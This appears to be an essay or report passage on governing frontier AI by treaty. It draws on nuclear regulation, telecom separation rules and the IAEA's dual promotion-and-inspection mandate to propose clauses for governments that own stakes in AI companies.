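### Duties that a court can enforce

Some agreements have required separation and set penalties for governments that don't comply. In 2009 the EU copied the wording of Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety into its own nuclear law, and in 2014, after Fukushima, it tightened the requirement. A nuclear regulator in the EU now may not take instructions from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, and must have its own budget. The European Commission can sue a government that disobeys, and the EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine it.

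Telephone law is a closer match for the problem of governments holding stakes in companies they regulate. Since 1997 the EU has required any member that keeps control of a telephone company to separate regulation structurally from ownership. Dozens of governments made a similar promise in the World Trade Organization, which can authorise trade retaliation against a country that breaks its commitments.

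Even an enforceable duty had limited effects. In Edwards and Waverman's figures on connection charges from the years just after the EU adopted its rule, state-owned companies still appeared to do better where the regulator had fewer legal safeguards. The EU also had advantages that a new treaty would lack, since its members already shared a court and wanted access to each other's markets. An AI agreement might need a comparable benefit to withhold, such as access to advanced chips.

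### A clause for states with shares in AI companies

An agreement limiting frontier AI might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require tests before release. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI already requires members to have oversight bodies that work independently and impartially. But it concerns human rights and democracy, and has no rule about governments that own shares in the companies they oversee. A frontier AI agreement could include a clause that imposes duties on those governments.

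| Duty | What the United States would have to change | How other members could check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose every public stake, including options and rights to revenue | Publish an official list of its holdings | Compare the list with companies' own filings |
| Name a regulator outside any ministry that holds a stake | Move model testing, and any power to stop a release, out of the Commerce Department | Read the law or order that sets up the regulator |
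| Use inspectors who do not report to such a ministry | Give inspectors their own managers and a legal right of entry | Interview inspectors and ask how often a superior overruled them |

Of the duties an agreement could impose, disclosure of financial interests would be the least burdensome and the easiest to check. It would have to cover more than shares, because the American tariff on chips bound for China gives the treasury a direct interest in export licences but would not appear on a list of shareholdings. It should also cover stakes held through public banks and state funds, or a government could avoid disclosing its shares by moving them there.

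Requiring governments to name a separate regulator would be more disruptive. Britain would have to move its AI Security Institute out of the department that runs the sovereign AI fund. The United States could give more of the work to the National Security Agency, but that agency belongs to the Defense Department, which has itself bought shares in companies. A rule that separated only ministries would not cover the conflict in the United Arab Emirates, where Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both the policy council and the companies, so the clause would also have to bar anyone from holding both kinds of post.

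The third duty is the hardest to check from outside. A government could give inspectors a separate office while the investing ministry still controlled their career advancement. Japan's experience suggests that reviewers should ask for cases where the regulator refused something the promoter wanted, rather than rely on an organisation chart.

### If the government itself opposes limits

A clause requiring separation determines who applies the rules but does not make them strict. A government that wants no limits on AI could create a properly separate regulator and give it weak rules to enforce, or appoint a head who shares its views. It could also leave the treaty.

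The US Constitution is another obstacle. The United States could promise to take model testing away from the Commerce Department, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it probably could not promise that the president would leave the new regulator's heads in office. A treaty would not solve this, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override the Constitution. The clause could therefore separate the regulator from the department that holds the shares, but the president, who boasts about the shares' price, could probably still remove the regulator's heads.

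Article 8 can rely on national regulators partly because a reactor accident usually does most of its damage in the country where it happens, so even a government that strongly favors nuclear power has a reason to want competent inspectors. That incentive is weaker for frontier AI, because a dangerous model could do harm anywhere and a government racing a rival might prefer a lenient regulator. A treaty between such governments would need to contain the limits itself, along with a way for outsiders to check compliance.

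To catch governments that may be cheating on their commitments not to build nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors visit plants, measure nuclear material and install seals and cameras. Foreign inspectors could similarly check how large computing centres are being used, and no president could dismiss them. Host governments could still obstruct them. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, which its agreement with the agency formally allowed.

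### The IAEA's two jobs

The IAEA itself has a combined mandate. Its 1957 statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The two jobs formed a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons would accept inspectors in return for help with nuclear medicine, farming, research and power. Different departments do the two jobs but report to the same director general.

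Combining promotion with inspection may slow the inspectors down. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals within the agency have sometimes delayed new inspection tools, and that it is unclear which goal should come first. But running aid projects can also give the agency leverage it would lack if it only inspected. In 2007 the IAEA's governing board suspended 22 of its 55 aid projects in Iran because of concerns about the country's nuclear programme.

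A different worry is that the aid itself helps countries build bombs. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supplies training, equipment and expert advice. Earlier research had left out this programme and looked at aid from one country to another. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), for example, studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements and found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a security threat.

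Brown and Kaplow used data on IAEA projects to test whether receiving the agency's aid has made countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons since 1971. They singled out aid related to the fuel cycle, the work from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. Some of the skills involved are also useful for making bomb material, while those from a cancer treatment project are much less so. They found that countries receiving fuel-cycle aid were significantly more likely to seek weapons.

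It is hard to tell whether the help with the fuel cycle or the desire for a bomb came first. A government that already hopes to build a bomb has a good reason to ask for such help, and statistical controls can't fully account for a secret intention. Only about a dozen countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons since 1971, so a few cases could change the result a lot.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but other research points the other way. Hymans (2011) had already argued, using the case of Yugoslavia, that civil cooperation can hamper a developing country's weapons work, for instance because contacts abroad help its best scientists to leave. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek weapons or, once they had begun to seek them,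 to get them. Miller accepts that power programmes add to a country's technical ability, but argues that they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and make sanctions more painful, since a country that depends on foreign fuel and parts has more to lose.

Miller's result doesn't refute Brown and Kaplow's, because building power reactors is different from receiving IAEA aid on the fuel cycle. Both could be right if reactors bring heavy scrutiny and some kinds of training do not. Neither study tests whether the IAEA's inspectors are more lenient with countries that its other staff are helping. The strongest evidence against having the IAEA both promote nuclear technology and inspect its use therefore concerns the aid it provides, and there is little evidence that promotion has biased its inspections.

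### An international agency for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI in June 2023, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea of a similar watchdog for AI. They were thinking mainly of inspection. In a blog post that May, OpenAI had described a purely regulatory international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their release.

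Other proposals would combine promotion and regulation in one agency, as the IAEA does. *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), from the Singapore research school RSIS, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would set norms to reduce the risks and train people in countries that are falling behind. Law and Ho (2023) ask directly whether to combine the roles in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*. Ho also co-wrote a paper that year with other researchers, describing separate international bodies, including one to set safety standards and another to widen access to advanced AI.

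Offering benefits would probably bring in more members, since a country with no frontier developer has little reason to join an agency that only restricts it. But the agency would have to choose the benefits carefully. Helping a country use a finished model to diagnose disease resembles the IAEA's medical projects, while supplying advanced chips or teaching people to train frontier models looks more like aid on the nuclear fuel cycle. The treaty could also assign the benefits to one body and inspections to another, and make access to the benefits conditional on passing an inspection. This would preserve the bargain without asking one director general to protect both programmes, although the two bodies might disagree over what counts as passing.

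In July 2026, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI, the same week that news broke of OpenAI's talks about giving the US government a stake. Axios suggested that the forum could let the government invest in developers without being so heavily involved in regulating them. But if the commerce secretary led the forum for the United States, the official who holds the government's shares would help write rules for both those developers and their foreign competitors. The American government might then favour standards that OpenAI already met and a Chinese or French developer did not.

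A chair from a country with no stake in any developer would reduce that problem, but the US government might then take the forum less seriously. If the forum only set standards, national governments would have to check whether companies followed them, much as the Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves inspection to national regulators.
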